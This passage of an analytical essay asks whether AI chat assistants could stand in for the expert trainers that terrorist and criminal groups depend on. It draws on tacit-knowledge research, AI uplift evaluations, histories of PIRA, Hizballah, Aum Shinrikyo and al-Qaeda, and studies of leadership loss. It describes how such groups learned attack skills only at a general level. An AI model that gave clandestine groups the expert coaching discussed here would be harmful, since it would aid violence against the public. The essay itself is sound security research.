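# Can AI assistants replace experts inside clandestine organizations?

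## What an expert does for a clandestine group, and what replacing one would mean

A clandestine organization, such as a terrorist group or a criminal network, must hide its members and its work from the state. Such groups tend to rely on a few experienced people, called expert intermediaries, who teach the others, solve their problems and help them make judgements. Some belong to the group and some are outside trainers. Groups lose these experts through attrition (arrest, death, accident or defection), and cannot advertise for replacements because they are in hiding.

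Chat assistants, general-purpose AI systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek that answer questions in conversation, might let a clandestine group do without its experts. If an assistant can do a specialist's work, arresting the specialist does the group less damage than it used to. People who never knew a specialist also gain more than an established group, which already had one. But if the assistant does only part of the work, or does it well only for someone who already knows the trade, groups that are already strong could benefit more. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what the expert did for the group.

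### Five jobs

A lawful trade shows the jobs more clearly than an underground one. Picture a master mechanic with a few apprentices.

A master mechanic gives an apprentice information, such as how tight a bolt should be or which part comes off first. The master also diagnoses problems. When an engine the apprentice has reassembled misfires, the master asks what the apprentice did and in what order, listens to the engine, and works back to the cause. The master demonstrates and corrects hands-on work, standing beside the apprentice and moving the apprentice's hand when the wrench goes on at a bad angle. The master judges whether things are ready (these brakes can go on the road) and whether people are (this apprentice can work alone). Finally, the master vouches for people. When another garage calls to ask whether a former apprentice is honest and competent, the master's word counts because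 the other garage knows the master.

These jobs have different requirements. Anyone can give information from a distance or in a book. Diagnosis requires a two-way exchange in which the apprentice notices and reports the right things. Correction requires someone to see the work. A judgement of readiness is useful only from someone who knows what "good enough" looks like, and vouching requires a reputation among people who can hold the person vouching to account.

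That fifth job probably matters more in a clandestine group than in a garage, since any newcomer might be an informer and nobody can call for references. It is also the job least like anything a chat assistant does, because the assistant has no history with the recruit and nothing to lose if the recruit turns out to work for the police. An assistant that could answer every question the workshop manual covers would take over one of the five jobs, and perhaps much of a second.

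### What the manual leaves out

The five jobs involve two kinds of knowledge. Explicit knowledge is what someone can write down and a reader can follow. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people gain by practice or by working beside someone skilled, and find hard to put into words. The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist turned philosopher, who wrote that "we can know more than we can tell" (quoted in infed's *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge*).

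Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, began with cycling and swimming. A cyclist can stay upright without being able to explain how, and may even have a mistaken theory of it. Polanyi argues that a skilled person attends to the whole performance while relying on many small details, such as a shift of weight or a touch on the handlebar. Attending to those details spoils the performance, as when a batsman looks at the bat and misses the ball.

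People do teach these skills, but Polanyi argued that instruction always leaves a gap, which pupils close by an intelligent effort of their own, and that in closing it they discover what the teacher could not say. Medical students learn lists of symptoms from textbooks, but the lists are useless until they learn to apply them at the bedside. So diagnosis is partly tacit too, although it looks like a matter of talk. In a passage that Veritas Journal's *Polanyi on Tradition and Authority* reproduces, Polanyi added that an apprentice who copies a master picks up even rules the master does not know. The political scientist Michael Kenney has applied a similar distinction to terrorists' practical knowledge.

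The best-known field study of the problem is *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), which followed the spread of a technique for building a new kind of laser. In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory had announced a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure, which other laboratories had been trying and failing to achieve. In the summer of 1971 the sociologist Harry Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed their members and later visited the North American laboratories that had helped them. The laser suited the study because it was easy to tell whether one worked.

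Nobody Collins spoke to had built the laser from written sources alone, although several had tried and much had been published by then. The laboratories that succeeded had learnt from a laboratory that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or staff exchanges. Another British group built what its members thought was an exact copy of a working laser, but they could not get it to run and gave up.

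In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins gave an example of what the readers had missed. The laser needed a short connection between a large, heavy capacitor and the top electrode. Visitors to a working laboratory had seen the metal frame that held the capacitor up near the electrode. People working from the circuit diagram sensibly put the capacitor on the bench, and the longer lead stopped the laser from working.

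Sometimes the experts did not know what mattered either. One source laboratory passed on equations for the shape of its electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A laboratory that took this seriously found the machining impossible. Yet a second British laboratory had filed the shape roughly from templates, an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins put the avoidable loss at perhaps six months and £2,000.

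Collins notes in a footnote that people twice described failing to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser. Every laboratory that successfully taught another had a working laser. A chat assistant is an extreme case of a source that has the particulars but no practical experience.

But the analogy has limits, some of which favour the assistant. Some of the contacts that worked were telephone calls, so words could convey a good deal when they answered a particular difficulty. Secrecy was also part of the trouble. The early articles claimed priority but gave few details, and some scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully without volunteering anything more. Collins also warned that the field was new and unusually well suited to making his point, and he would not say that building the laser from published sources was impossible. A much fuller article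 had recently appeared, with scale drawings and part numbers, and an American laboratory was working from it, though it had begun by telephoning the authors.

### Which parts of know-how can travel as words

*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) sorts the obstacles grouped under the word "tacit" into five kinds. Concealed knowledge is what experts keep back or journals have no room for. Mismatched salience means that expert and learner attend to different things, so the expert does not think to mention a point and the learner does not know to ask. Ostensive knowledge has to be conveyed by pointing, showing or feeling. Unrecognized knowledge is something the expert does without realizing that it matters. The fifth kind covers abilities, such as speaking a native language, that people exercise without knowing how they do it.

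For about 20 years, a Moscow group had reported that sapphire crystals ring for an extraordinarily long time after being struck, and nobody in the West could reproduce the measurement. A group from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and one of the Russians then worked for a week in Glasgow. The Glasgow group did not reproduce the result during either visit, but succeeded in June 1999, when the Russian returned.

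The Glasgow group learnt mostly small things. The Russian repeated runs for days, changing things by tiny amounts, where the Scots would have accepted the first steady reading. The thread that held the crystal needed a film of grease, and no one could write down how much. One of the Scots could tell by looking that a run had had slightly too little, which is a small example of the fourth job, judging readiness. Trust also kept the visitors going through months of failure, because a few days in Moscow had made them sure that the Russian results were genuine, though they had never seen one. Collins concluded that a learner needs to know how hard a task is, because someone who expects to learn to ride a bicycle within a minute will decide that bicycles do not work.

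An assistant seems able to supply some of these kinds of knowledge better than others. It can supply concealed knowledge if someone has published it. It should handle mismatched salience better than a manual does, because a learner can describe a failure and get questions back, but a beginner may leave out the one fact that matters. Ostensive knowledge is harder still to supply. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) concludes that an assistant useful to low-skilled people at the bench would probably need vision, video and voice. Knowledge that experts do not realize they have seldom gets into the text an assistant learns from. Some knowledge may not belong to any individual. Taber (2013), reviewing a later book by Collins, describes its claim that much tacit knowledge belongs to a society as a whole and that people draw on it by living there.

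None of these barriers is permanent. Collins also described how difficult procedures become routine. People learn the skill through contact with those who have it, science explains what used to be a knack, or someone packages the procedure in a "turnkey" form that needs no knack. Car repair is an example of the turnkey form. Modern cars generate fault codes, so an apprentice with a cheap code reader can now find faults that mechanics once needed experience to recognize by ear. A group's need for experts can therefore fall for reasons unrelated to chat assistants.

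### Better than what?

Uplift is how much better people do with an AI system than they would have done with the other resources available. What would have happened without the system is called the counterfactual. An apprentice whose master has left still has the workshop manual, a search engine and thousands of repair videos, so only what the assistant adds to these counts as uplift. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) defines harmful uplift as the marginal advantage a determined user gets from a model over open documents, search engines and ordinary software.

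AI developers use the same idea to decide when a model has become dangerous. One safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), sets a threshold that comes close to describing an expert intermediary: "expert-level, interactive instruction" that would let a non-expert succeed with a weapon of mass destruction, beyond what other public research or tools allow.

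Organizations use the word "uplift" differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research organization RAND counts any gain in human performance from access to AI, the UK's AI safety institute uses the term for bad actors and harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for improvement from one model version to the next. A figure for uplift therefore means little without knowing who the participants were, what they were doing and what the comparison group had to work with.

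*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting safety tests, points out that search engines now have AI built in, and that people in an "internet only" comparison group can use a chat assistant at home after hours. Measured uplift could therefore shrink even as assistants improve, because the comparison group has AI too.

Sceptics rest much of their case on what terrorists could already do without AI. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?*, a May 2026 article in the journal *CTC Sentinel*, argues that terrorists who use language models for research make better use of information that was already online, which makes them more efficient but gives them no new capability. This argument is persuasive for supplying information but weaker for diagnosis, where the older tools were poor, because a search engine cannot ask what the apprentice did before the engine misfired.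 Accounts of actual use do not settle the matter either. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* notes that the Boko Haram interviews do not measure how much AI improved what the group could do.

### Four outcomes, and how to recognize them

Uplift compares an assistant with a search engine, while replacement compares it with an expert. Suppose apprentices complete 30 repairs in 100 with manuals and videos, 45 with a chat assistant, and 70 with a master at hand. The assistant adds 15 repairs and the master adds 40, so the assistant makes up three-eighths of the loss when the master is absent.

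If apprentices who still have their master also get the assistant and reach 75, the master adds 30 points to what the assistant alone achieves, down from 40. The assistant is then a substitute, because it does some of the expert's work. If they reach 95, the master adds 50, and the assistant is a complement, because it makes the expert more productive. In general, if *S* is the result with search tools, *A* with the assistant, *E* with the expert and *B* with both, the expert's value is *E* − *S* without the assistant and *B* − *A* with it. The assistant is a substitute if it lowers that value and a complement if it raises it. If the value falls to zero, the assistant has replaced the expert entirely.

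Apprentices without a master improve from 30 to 45 repairs in 100 in both versions, so even solid evidence that beginners do better with an assistant cannot show by itself whether experts matter less. Easy tasks also bias the result toward substitution. If apprentices with a master already manage 95 repairs in 100, the assistant can barely improve their results, even if it complements the master.

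Full substitution would be visible if a group's only specialist were arrested, nobody replaced them, and the work went on as well as before. Over time, groups would stop spending money and taking risks to find and protect specialists, and outsiders with no contacts would perform about as well as trained members. The work might also continue because the specialist had already trained a successor, so each case would need to be checked for this.

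With partial substitution, the assistant does some of the expert's five jobs and the expert does the rest. Members take their factual questions to the assistant but still go to the expert for hands-on correction or a final check. One specialist can then serve more people, and losing that specialist still harms the group, though less than before. In a controlled trial, partial substitution would show up as beginners with an assistant improving on written tasks and much less on physical ones.

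If an assistant complements experts instead of replacing them, trained people gain more from it than novices do, groups with specialists pull further ahead of groups without them, and specialists can charge more. The arrest of a specialist then hurts the group more than before.

The remaining outcome is that the role shifts to a new kind of specialist. Somebody has to ask good questions, notice wrong answers and decide which answers are safe to act on, and a group may give this work to an AI unit, a team that questions AI systems for everyone else. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) covers interviews with former Boko Haram members that point to such an arrangement. Outsiders can easily mistake this shift for full substitution, because the old expert goes and the work continues. Who uses the assistant shows which has happened.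 The group has become less dependent on particular people if ordinary members question the assistant themselves. But if only a few trusted and trained operators may use it, the group depends on them instead, and their arrest should set it back much as the loss of the old expert did.

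## Case histories: how underground groups teach and store skill

Most of what researchers know about teaching inside clandestine organizations comes from histories of particular groups. The most systematic comparison is *Aptitude for Destruction* (2005), a study that Brian Jackson led at RAND with funding from the US Department of Justice. Jackson and colleagues took a model from research on ordinary companies, in which an organization learns by acquiring knowledge, interpreting it, distributing it among its members and storing it for later. They applied the model to five groups:

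- the Provisional Irish Republican Army (PIRA), which fought British rule in Northern Ireland
- Hizballah, a Lebanese movement that Iran and Syria have armed and trained
- Jemaah Islamiyah (JI), a smaller Islamist group with ties to al-Qaeda
- Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult
- the radical environmentalists who act under the names Earth Liberation Front and Animal Liberation Front

In this model, a skill belongs to the organization only once the group can use it without relying on the person who brought it. A group that completes all four processes has therefore replaced the expert on its own. The case histories show how hard this was before chat assistants existed.

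### Acquiring, interpreting, distributing and storing

PIRA's mortars are RAND's main example of acquisition. Early in PIRA's campaign, the army and police strengthened their bases, and the group's usual weapons stopped working against them. PIRA chose to build mortars rather than try to buy them abroad, reportedly starting with explicit knowledge from military reference books. The early mortars missed their targets, failed to go off, and killed civilians and some of PIRA's own members. Its engineers learned the rest from these failures, changing the designs over many years until mortars became a standard part of the group's arsenal.

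The histories do not record how many of PIRA's failures a good description could have explained, so it is unclear whether a chat assistant would have saved the group months or years.

Interpretation means working out what an experience or a piece of information is worth. On Christmas Eve 2000, JI set 38 bombs, and almost half did not explode. The group reviewed its operations afterwards, and its later bombings were more reliable. PIRA held similar reviews. RAND points out that interpretation depends on who holds the relevant knowledge. The PIRA members who fired the mortars could judge their own tactics, but they probably had to report technical faults to the engineers, who could understand them.

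This process is the closest to the master mechanic's diagnosis, and researchers know the least about it. Jackson and colleagues found a fair amount on how the five groups obtained weapons and recruited specialists, but almost nothing on how the groups decided that something had worked or what they changed as a result. The case histories therefore offer the least evidence about the job where an assistant that can ask questions might matter most.

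The radical environmentalists are an extreme case of distribution. They have no hierarchy that could run a training programme, so they publish manuals openly, and strangers who never meet a member can act on them. This works because the movement keeps to tactics such as vandalism and arson, which people can learn from a document because they demand little tacit knowledge. If AI assistants can teach more than documents can, movements of this kind have the most room to become more ambitious, though they would also have to want to do so.

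Groups with more demanding skills face a trade-off. Spreading knowledge widely protects it, but every meeting and message gives the police a chance to find the group. PIRA moved from an open structure to small closed cells for safety, but never fully made the change because members still had to pass on some kinds of knowledge in person. An assistant might ease this problem for explicit knowledge, since members could ask it routine questions instead of contacting each other. It would help less with the knowledge that PIRA members had to pass on in person.

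New groups keep nearly all their knowledge in their members' heads. Hizballah began that way, choosing people for special tasks from its leaders' inner circle, whose members had built up skill over long service. It later created specialist units, each of which trained its own people and focused on one kind of work, and set up a formal process for writing doctrine. RAND credits the units with spreading improvements more broadly than the inner circle had. Manuals, rituals and allied groups can also hold knowledge, and all of them give a group some protection against losing skills when it loses members.

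### Learning takes prior knowledge, time and a safe place

An organization's ability to use new knowledge, which management researchers call absorptive capacity, depends heavily on what its members already know. PIRA's first attempts with rocket-propelled grenades mostly failed because nobody had the background to use them well. After gaining experience, the group used them more effectively and later made its own.

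A group still needs this background when it has expert help. In the 1990s Hizballah's state sponsors gave it guided antitank missiles and trained its members to use them. The training came from regular armies, whose large units can defend themselves after they fire. Hizballah's small teams could not, so the group had to work out its own doctrine. Its teachers were experts with working equipment, which Collins found essential among the laser builders, but their advice still did not fit. A chat assistant knows a group's circumstances only from what the user types, so it could easily make the same mistake.

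If absorptive capacity matters as much as RAND suggests, a new source of knowledge should help capable groups more than weak ones, and an assistant would tend to complement expertise. But the evidence is thin, because all five groups were good learners and the researchers did not follow any poor learners in detail. It is therefore unclear how much of the difference between strong and weak groups comes from prior knowledge.

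PIRA, Hizballah and Aum also had places where they could experiment away from direct pressure, and RAND suspects that this separates groups that learn well from those that do not. PIRA's unit in South Armagh, on the Irish border, had unusually stable membership. Its members worked together for years, made fewer mistakes than other units and introduced many of the group's new methods. An AI assistant cannot provide a safe place to experiment or years of experience working together.

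An AI assistant might save a group time, as Hizballah's sponsors did. When Hizballah's equipment proved inadequate, its sponsors sent better equipment. PIRA had to solve such problems itself, which used up effort it could have spent learning something else. An assistant that handled routine questions could similarly free a group's specialists for other work, which would favour groups that have specialists.

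Most groups are less inventive than these five. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a 2026 brief from a Washington policy institute, describes terrorist groups as conservative and inclined to use methods they know will work. A failed innovation wastes scarce resources and embarrasses the group, and experiments expose it to surveillance. The brief predicts that groups will adopt AI tools already in common use, which will make less skilled people modestly more competent. It also predicts that AI will not replace trust, financing, coordination or experience.

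### Kenney's argument about written instructions

Michael Kenney goes further in *Beyond the Internet* (2010), disputing the common belief that the internet had become a dependable training ground for terrorists.

1. An attack takes two kinds of knowledge, for which Kenney uses Greek words. Techne is abstract technical knowledge, and metis is practical know-how.
2. Techne breaks down into explicit steps, so a manual or an instructor can pass it on, and it is the same everywhere.
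3. Metis grows gradually, through doing the thing itself. It also varies from place to place, so what someone learns in one setting may be useless in another.
4. The internet spreads techne well, along with ideology, but it is a poor way to spread metis.
5. People who train only online therefore lack something that attacks require, which may explain why al-Qaeda made so little use of the internet for training.

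Metis overlaps with tacit knowledge but emphasizes knowing a particular place. Kenney set out the cases for the argument in *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy* (National Institute of Justice, 2010), after five months of fieldwork in Britain and Spain that included interviews with militants, police and intelligence analysts.

The clearest case is that of two September 11 hijackers, Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar. Both had trained in Afghanistan and fought in Bosnia, and al-Qaeda meant them to be pilots. They could not learn English or finish flight training, and they needed local help even to rent a flat in California. The men who replaced them as pilots, including Mohammed Atta, had lived in Germany for years and already knew how to get by in a Western country.

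The bombers of Madrid in 2004 and London in 2005 had the same advantage. Most of the Madrid group were long-settled residents or Spanish citizens, and several had worked in drug trafficking, which gave them contacts and practical experience of crime. The London bombers grew up in Britain. Two of them had trained in Pakistan, but Kenney thinks this only added to what they already had. By contrast, the medical doctors behind the failed attacks in London and Glasgow in 2007 lacked practical skill, and their education did not make up for it.

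These cases are good evidence that instructions are not enough, but weaker evidence of where the missing knowledge comes from. The London bombers had both local knowledge and training abroad, so it is unclear from their success which mattered more. According to the British government's official account, an experienced person had more likely than not advised them, but investigators had not established how they learnt.

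Metis also covers two different kinds of knowledge. Al-Hazmi and al-Mihdhar mostly lacked language skills and everyday local knowledge, much of which is written down. Chat assistants translate well and can explain how to rent a flat, so this part of metis has become easier to get from a distance since Kenney wrote. The other part is manual skill and judgement under pressure, and Kenney's premise still looks sound for that. Mentors have a smaller role in the argument than one might expect, because Kenney counts much of what instructors teach in camps as techne, which takes practice to turn into competence.

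Practice puts a group at risk of discovery, but if the group cuts practice short to stay hidden, its members make mistakes, some of which observant police officers will notice. An assistant might reduce the number of attempts someone needs by explaining what went wrong in the last one. It cannot remove the need for practice, so the dilemma would remain in a milder form.

### Online manuals and an online course

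Not everyone agreed that online training was weak. Soon after the bombings in London and at Sharm al-Sheikh in Egypt, the Jamestown Foundation's *Assessing London and Sharm al-Sheikh* suggested that al-Qaeda's long effort to train people over the internet might be "bearing fruit", though it was not yet clear who had directed the attacks.

In *The Internet* (2008), Anne Stenersen examined what al-Qaeda's supporters had put online and found a vast amount of training literature but few organized efforts to teach anyone with it. The websites were a "resource bank" that self-radicalized sympathizers largely ran and used for themselves, not a virtual camp directed by al-Qaeda.

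Stenersen's finding fits Kenney's conclusion but weakens one of the inferences behind it. Kenney suggests that al-Qaeda made little use of online training because it was of limited value, but hardly anyone may have properly tried it. How people used an online library without teachers is weak evidence of how well they could learn from a remote teacher.

Stenersen's *'Bomb-making for Beginners'* studies a course that jihadists ran on an online forum in April and May 2011. Experienced trainers had been killed, and the course was an early attempt to make up for lost experts with remote teaching. It attracted a lot of interest but few active participants.

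The result is hard to interpret because low participation could mean that people found remote instruction useless, feared being watched, or preferred reading about violence to preparing it. Only the first explanation would support Kenney's argument. An assistant would reduce the fear of being watched somewhat, because users would not have to post in front of strangers, some of whom may be police. If the third explanation is right, better teaching would make little difference, because too few pupils were committed.

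In *Jihad on Main Street*, Lohmann examined all 26 jihadist plots and attacks in the United States after September 11 and classed seven as serious. Among plots involving explosives, contact with established organizations and access to training camps explained why some plotters could build serious bombs and others could not. Plots with firearms needed a separate explanation. This agrees with Kenney and suggests that the value of an expert depends on the task. With only seven serious cases, though, classifying one or two plots differently could change these findings.

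Experienced groups read online material too. The political scientist Andrew Mumford describes a 2015 warning from a senior police officer in Northern Ireland that dissident republicans were studying Taliban and Islamic State methods, mainly over the internet. The officer did not report that this effort had succeeded. People with a background in the work can probably do more with written instructions than beginners can.

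### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo's record suggests that instructions, money and education cannot replace practical experience. The cult had wealth and trained scientists, and it worked for years without effective interference from the police. In 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway and killed 13 people, but its biological weapons programme, on which it also spent heavily, failed.

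*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011) gives the fullest account of the cult's biological and chemical weapons programmes. It draws on extensive interviews with leading members, some of them on death row, according to NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. The study stresses the cult's hierarchy, which let a leader whom nobody contradicted start and fund a programme without argument, but also led to the work being misdirected. At the study's launch, Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, said that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", while a trained chemist can follow written instructions in a familiar field (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011).

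RAND's explanation is different but compatible. Aum collected published scientific literature and apparently meant to teach itself the rest. It did not look for people with practical experience of the work. The programme was also far from anything the cult had done before, so it had little knowledge to build on.

These accounts give mixed evidence on whether an assistant could replace experts. An assistant might in principle reduce a shortage of practical experience, to the extent that experience can be put into words. It would probably help less with a bad hierarchy, since its advice would have reached the same leaders who were already misdirecting their own scientists. Nobody can separate these two causes of failure in a single case. Aum's failures do show that discouragement is not a reliable safeguard, since Bleek concludes in *CNS Issue Brief* that repeated failure did not deter the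 cult.

### Getting skill from other groups

Groups that lacked skill usually looked for people who had it. Forest (2013) cites estimates that several thousand training camps opened in Afghanistan between 1980 and 1989, during the war against the Soviet Union, with veterans of other armed groups among the instructors. The people running a camp do several of the expert's jobs, including vouching for its graduates.

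State sponsors provide similar help. RAND considers Iran's intelligence training especially valuable to Hizballah because it improved the group's capacity to learn other things. JI learnt about explosives through its ties with al-Qaeda. RAND adds that such exchanges work better when the two sides have compatible aims and cultures.

A later RAND study, *Sharing the Dragon's Teeth* (2007), by Kim Cragin and colleagues, examined how 11 groups exchanged technology in three places: Mindanao in the Philippines, the West Bank and Gaza, and south-western Colombia, where PIRA members had contact with the FARC guerrillas. In *Why Terrorist Groups Form International Alliances* (2018), the political scientist Tricia Bacon argues that groups seek allies mainly because of weaknesses they cannot fix themselves, such as a lack of training, and then choose partners based on shared ideology and trust. Alliances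 therefore tend to form around a few hubs, of which al-Qaeda was the most important in recent decades.

If Bacon is right, easy access to expert advice could loosen these ties a little by giving groups one less reason to seek an ally. Hubs would still offer sanctuary and reputation. The effect would probably be larger for groups that no hub will accept, since they have had no instructors at all.

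### Who gets into the record

Jackson and colleagues chose their five groups because they had a reputation for innovation, and left out al-Qaeda because it was changing too fast to study alongside the others. They mention less successful groups only briefly, and note that a group that carries out a few attacks and vanishes is hard to assess. Such histories over-represent organizations that lasted, which are the most likely to have had good teachers. Accounts of foiled plots have the opposite bias, because incompetent plotters get caught and the press covers their trials heavily.

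The documents are also selective. RAND observes that outsiders know about most groups' internal manuals only because the authorities seized them. Trial records overrepresent contact between people, because prosecutors look for meetings, calls and trips to camps that help prove a conspiracy. A defendant's solitary reading leaves less evidence and matters less to the charge. Researchers who rely on these records may well overestimate the importance of human teachers.

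Case histories help trace how a particular skill reached a group and where the process broke down. They are a poor way to measure how often this happens or how much a teacher added, because nobody observed the same group without the teacher. Analysts often return to Aum because there are so few other cases, but one cult with an unusual leader is a weak basis for a general rule.

Every group in these histories learnt its skills before chat assistants existed. Readers could not ask PIRA's reference books questions, and they mostly got no answers from the websites Stenersen studied. Kenney's claim that written instructions carry techne but little metis is therefore about text that does not respond to its readers.

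### Virtual planners

The nearest precedent for responsive remote advice is the virtual planner, a group member who coaches attackers online. The Islamic State used this method most, starting in about 2014. Members in Syria found sympathizers abroad through social media, then encouraged and advised them in private messages, sometimes up to the day of an attack. One of the best-known planners was Junaid Hussain, a British hacker who died in an American air strike in Syria in August 2015.

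Alexander Meleagrou-Hitchens and Seamus Hughes reported in a 2017 article for *CTC Sentinel* that at least eight of the 38 plots and attacks the Islamic State inspired in the United States in the three years to March 2017 involved online communication with one of these coaches. The practice was common enough to matter, though most plots went ahead without it.

Analysts disagreed about how much the coaches contributed. Daveed Gartenstein-Ross and Madeleine Blackman, also writing in 2017, called virtual planning a critical innovation. It let the Islamic State guide attacks in countries that its trained members could not easily enter, and it made people who would once have acted alone part of the group's campaign. The political scientist John Mueller reviewed American cases later that year and judged that the coaches had achieved little and that the people they coached were often inept.

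Both sides may be right, because a planner could make an attack more likely, and make it useful to the Islamic State as propaganda, without making the attacker more skilled. Of the master mechanic's five jobs, planners could give information and discuss problems, but they could not correct anyone's hands-on work. They could offer something close to vouching, because a sympathizer who spoke to a planner had dealt with the Islamic State itself and could feel accepted by it.

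A general-purpose chat assistant is always available, cannot be killed in an air strike, and probably knows more about most subjects than Hussain did. But it does not belong to the group, and its developers train it to refuse this kind of help, though the training is imperfect. CSIS worries more about chatbots that extremists might adapt into recruiters and mentors, which could answer a person's doubts and keep them committed over a long period. Such a system would copy the planner's personal role more closely than a commercial assistant does.

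How well an assistant could replace a virtual planner therefore depends on whether the planners mattered mainly for their advice or their encouragement. This is hard to tell from the published cases, because the same person usually gave both in the same conversation.

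## Case histories and statistics: how groups lose their specialists

A clandestine group can lose a specialist through arrest, killing, accident, defection or retirement, and some of these do more damage than others.

An arrest removes a specialist and may also reveal what they knew to the police. Italian authorities, for example, used intelligence from captured leaders of the Red Brigades, a left-wing armed group, to dismantle what remained of it (Johnston 2012, *Does Decapitation Work?*). A death reveals less, though it may bring in recruits. Accidents probably affect technical members most, because they do the dangerous work. Retirement is the least damaging loss, since a retired specialist may still answer questions.

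Defection does the same damage as arrest, except that a defector is a more willing witness, and fear of defection can harm a group more than the defectors do. Sabri al-Banna, who led the Palestinian Abu Nidal Organization, came to believe that members were plotting against him and ordered the murder of 170 followers in a single night, according to Price (2012), in *Targeting Top Terrorists*.

Price also counted how the leaders of terrorist groups leave. In 204 of 299 leadership changes between 1970 and 2008, the leader was killed or captured. In the other 95, the leader was expelled, resigned, died naturally or by accident, or took the group into politics under a ceasefire. Nobody seems to have made a similar count for technical specialists.

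### Why secrecy slows replacement

A clandestine group has trouble replacing a lost specialist the way a garage replaces its master mechanic, by advertising, calling former apprentices and reading old job sheets. Its cells often stay separate so that a captured member cannot expose the rest. A cell that loses its specialist may therefore not know who else in the organization has the skill. Price notes that even in a group with a formal hierarchy, some members probably do not understand it.

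Little of the work is written down either. Price gives two reasons why terrorist leaders avoid recording how their groups operate. Written procedures help a group learn, but a state that captures them can use them to destroy the group. Leaders also fear their subordinates and hesitate to teach anyone enough to take over. Abimael Guzmán, who led the Shining Path in Peru, was so afraid of a coup that he prepared nobody to command in his absence. A specialist could easily have the same motive for withholding knowledge, since being irreplaceable brings status and protection.

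Even a group that finds a suitable successor risks discovery while that person practises, which is the dilemma Kenney described.

*The terrorist's dilemma*, a 2013 book by the Princeton political scientist Shapiro, traces these difficulties to a general trade-off between secrecy and control. Operatives may waste money or attack people whom the leaders would rather leave alone. To prevent this, leaders have to check on them, collect accounts and punish offenders, but the state can exploit every message or record this produces. Leaders who cut these contacts are safer but lose control of what their members do.

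Many groups keep records despite the risk. Boing Boing (2013), summarizing an article by Shapiro in *Foreign Affairs*, reports that successful leaders from the IRA to al-Qaeda kept detailed records of pay, plans and spending. Capturing a leader can therefore unravel the organization, but groups run without such records carry out chaotic and self-defeating attacks.

This seems to contradict Price, who expects leaders to write little down, but the two accounts may concern different documents. A ledger shows who received money and for what, which helps a leader control a specialist but does not help replace one. If that is right, a group can take on the risks of keeping records and still have only a few members who have its technical skills.

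### What happens when groups lose their leaders

Most of the statistical research on attrition concerns leaders. Price followed 207 terrorist groups in 65 countries from 1970 to 2008. Each group had made at least four attacks, one of them fatal, or appeared on a major state's list of terrorist organizations. Price estimated how the killing or capture of a leader affected how long a group lasted. The study used a survival model, which medical researchers use to compare how long patients live under different treatments.

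Groups that lost a leader this way were 3.6 to 6.7 times as likely to end as groups that had not, depending on how long Price assumed the effect to last. Losing a leader in its first year made a group almost nine times as likely to end. The effect was about half as large once a group was ten years old, and after about twenty years there may have been none.

Jordan (2019), by contrast, examined 1,276 arrests and killings of leaders between 1970 and 2016 and found no statistically significant effect on whether a group survived. *Leadership Decapitation* also reports that the most active groups became more active afterwards. In an earlier study by Jordan, summarized in The Wilson Quarterly (2010), 70 percent of the groups that kept their leaders collapsed, a higher share than among groups that lost one. In Price's data, 70 percent of the groups that lost a leader had ended by 2008.

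Part of the disagreement comes from timing. Jordan's earlier study measured whether a group lasted two years after losing its leader. Price considers two years too short and compares it to judging chemotherapy by its early side effects. A simple comparison of shares is also biased, because groups that last longer give the police more years to catch a leader. This can make losing a leader look like a sign of strength. Price's model reduces this problem by following each group year by year.

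The choice of which groups to include could matter too. Feeble groups often fold before anyone arrests their leaders, so a dataset that includes many of them will make groups that kept their leaders look fragile. Price's entry rule excludes most such groups. But a state that is good at catching leaders is probably also good at other things that end groups, and Price adjusted for this using national income per head, which is a crude measure. Johnston thinks the designs of nearly all the earlier studies make it hard to draw credible conclusions about cause.

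Price and Jordan agree that old groups withstand the loss of a leader better than young ones. Jordan attributes this partly to bureaucracy, meaning rules that outlast the people who follow them and a clear division of jobs.

Losing a leader can even push a group to build such rules. The United States killed Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the founder of al-Qaeda in Iraq, in June 2006. In *Book Review Roundtable* (Tankel, Whiteside and colleagues, 2021), Craig Whiteside argues that al-Zarqawi's death led the group to standardize how it chose leaders, so that authority came from the post instead of the person. The group later became the Islamic State, and Whiteside considers the killing the clearest example of targeting leaders backfiring.

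These results do not transfer easily to technical specialists. Price left out everyone below the top leaders because public information about them was too poor. Price's explanation also concerns things a specialist need not provide, such as charisma and an ideology that only the leader can interpret. Drug cartels are violent and secret too, but Price argues that they replace their bosses quickly because the money attracts successors. When Colombian and American forces killed Pablo Escobar, the head of the Medellín cartel, in 1993, the cocaine trade continued.

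How hard a specialist is to replace probably depends more on how many people outside the group could do the job than on anything the leadership studies measured. A specialist who works for pay resembles a cartel boss more than a prophet, which suggests quick replacement, but far fewer people may have a rare technical skill than want to run a cartel.

### Fighters, and the few studies that measure skill

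Israel's campaign against suicide bombers provides data on losses at lower ranks. *What Happened to Suicide Bombings in Israel?* (Kaplan, Mintz and colleagues, 2005) models the rate of bombings as a function of a "terror stock", the number of people available to plan and carry them out. Arrests and killings reduce the stock, and recruitment refills it. Kaplan and colleagues fitted the model to three years of data, in which bombings rose until March 2002 and then fell steeply until the end of 2003.

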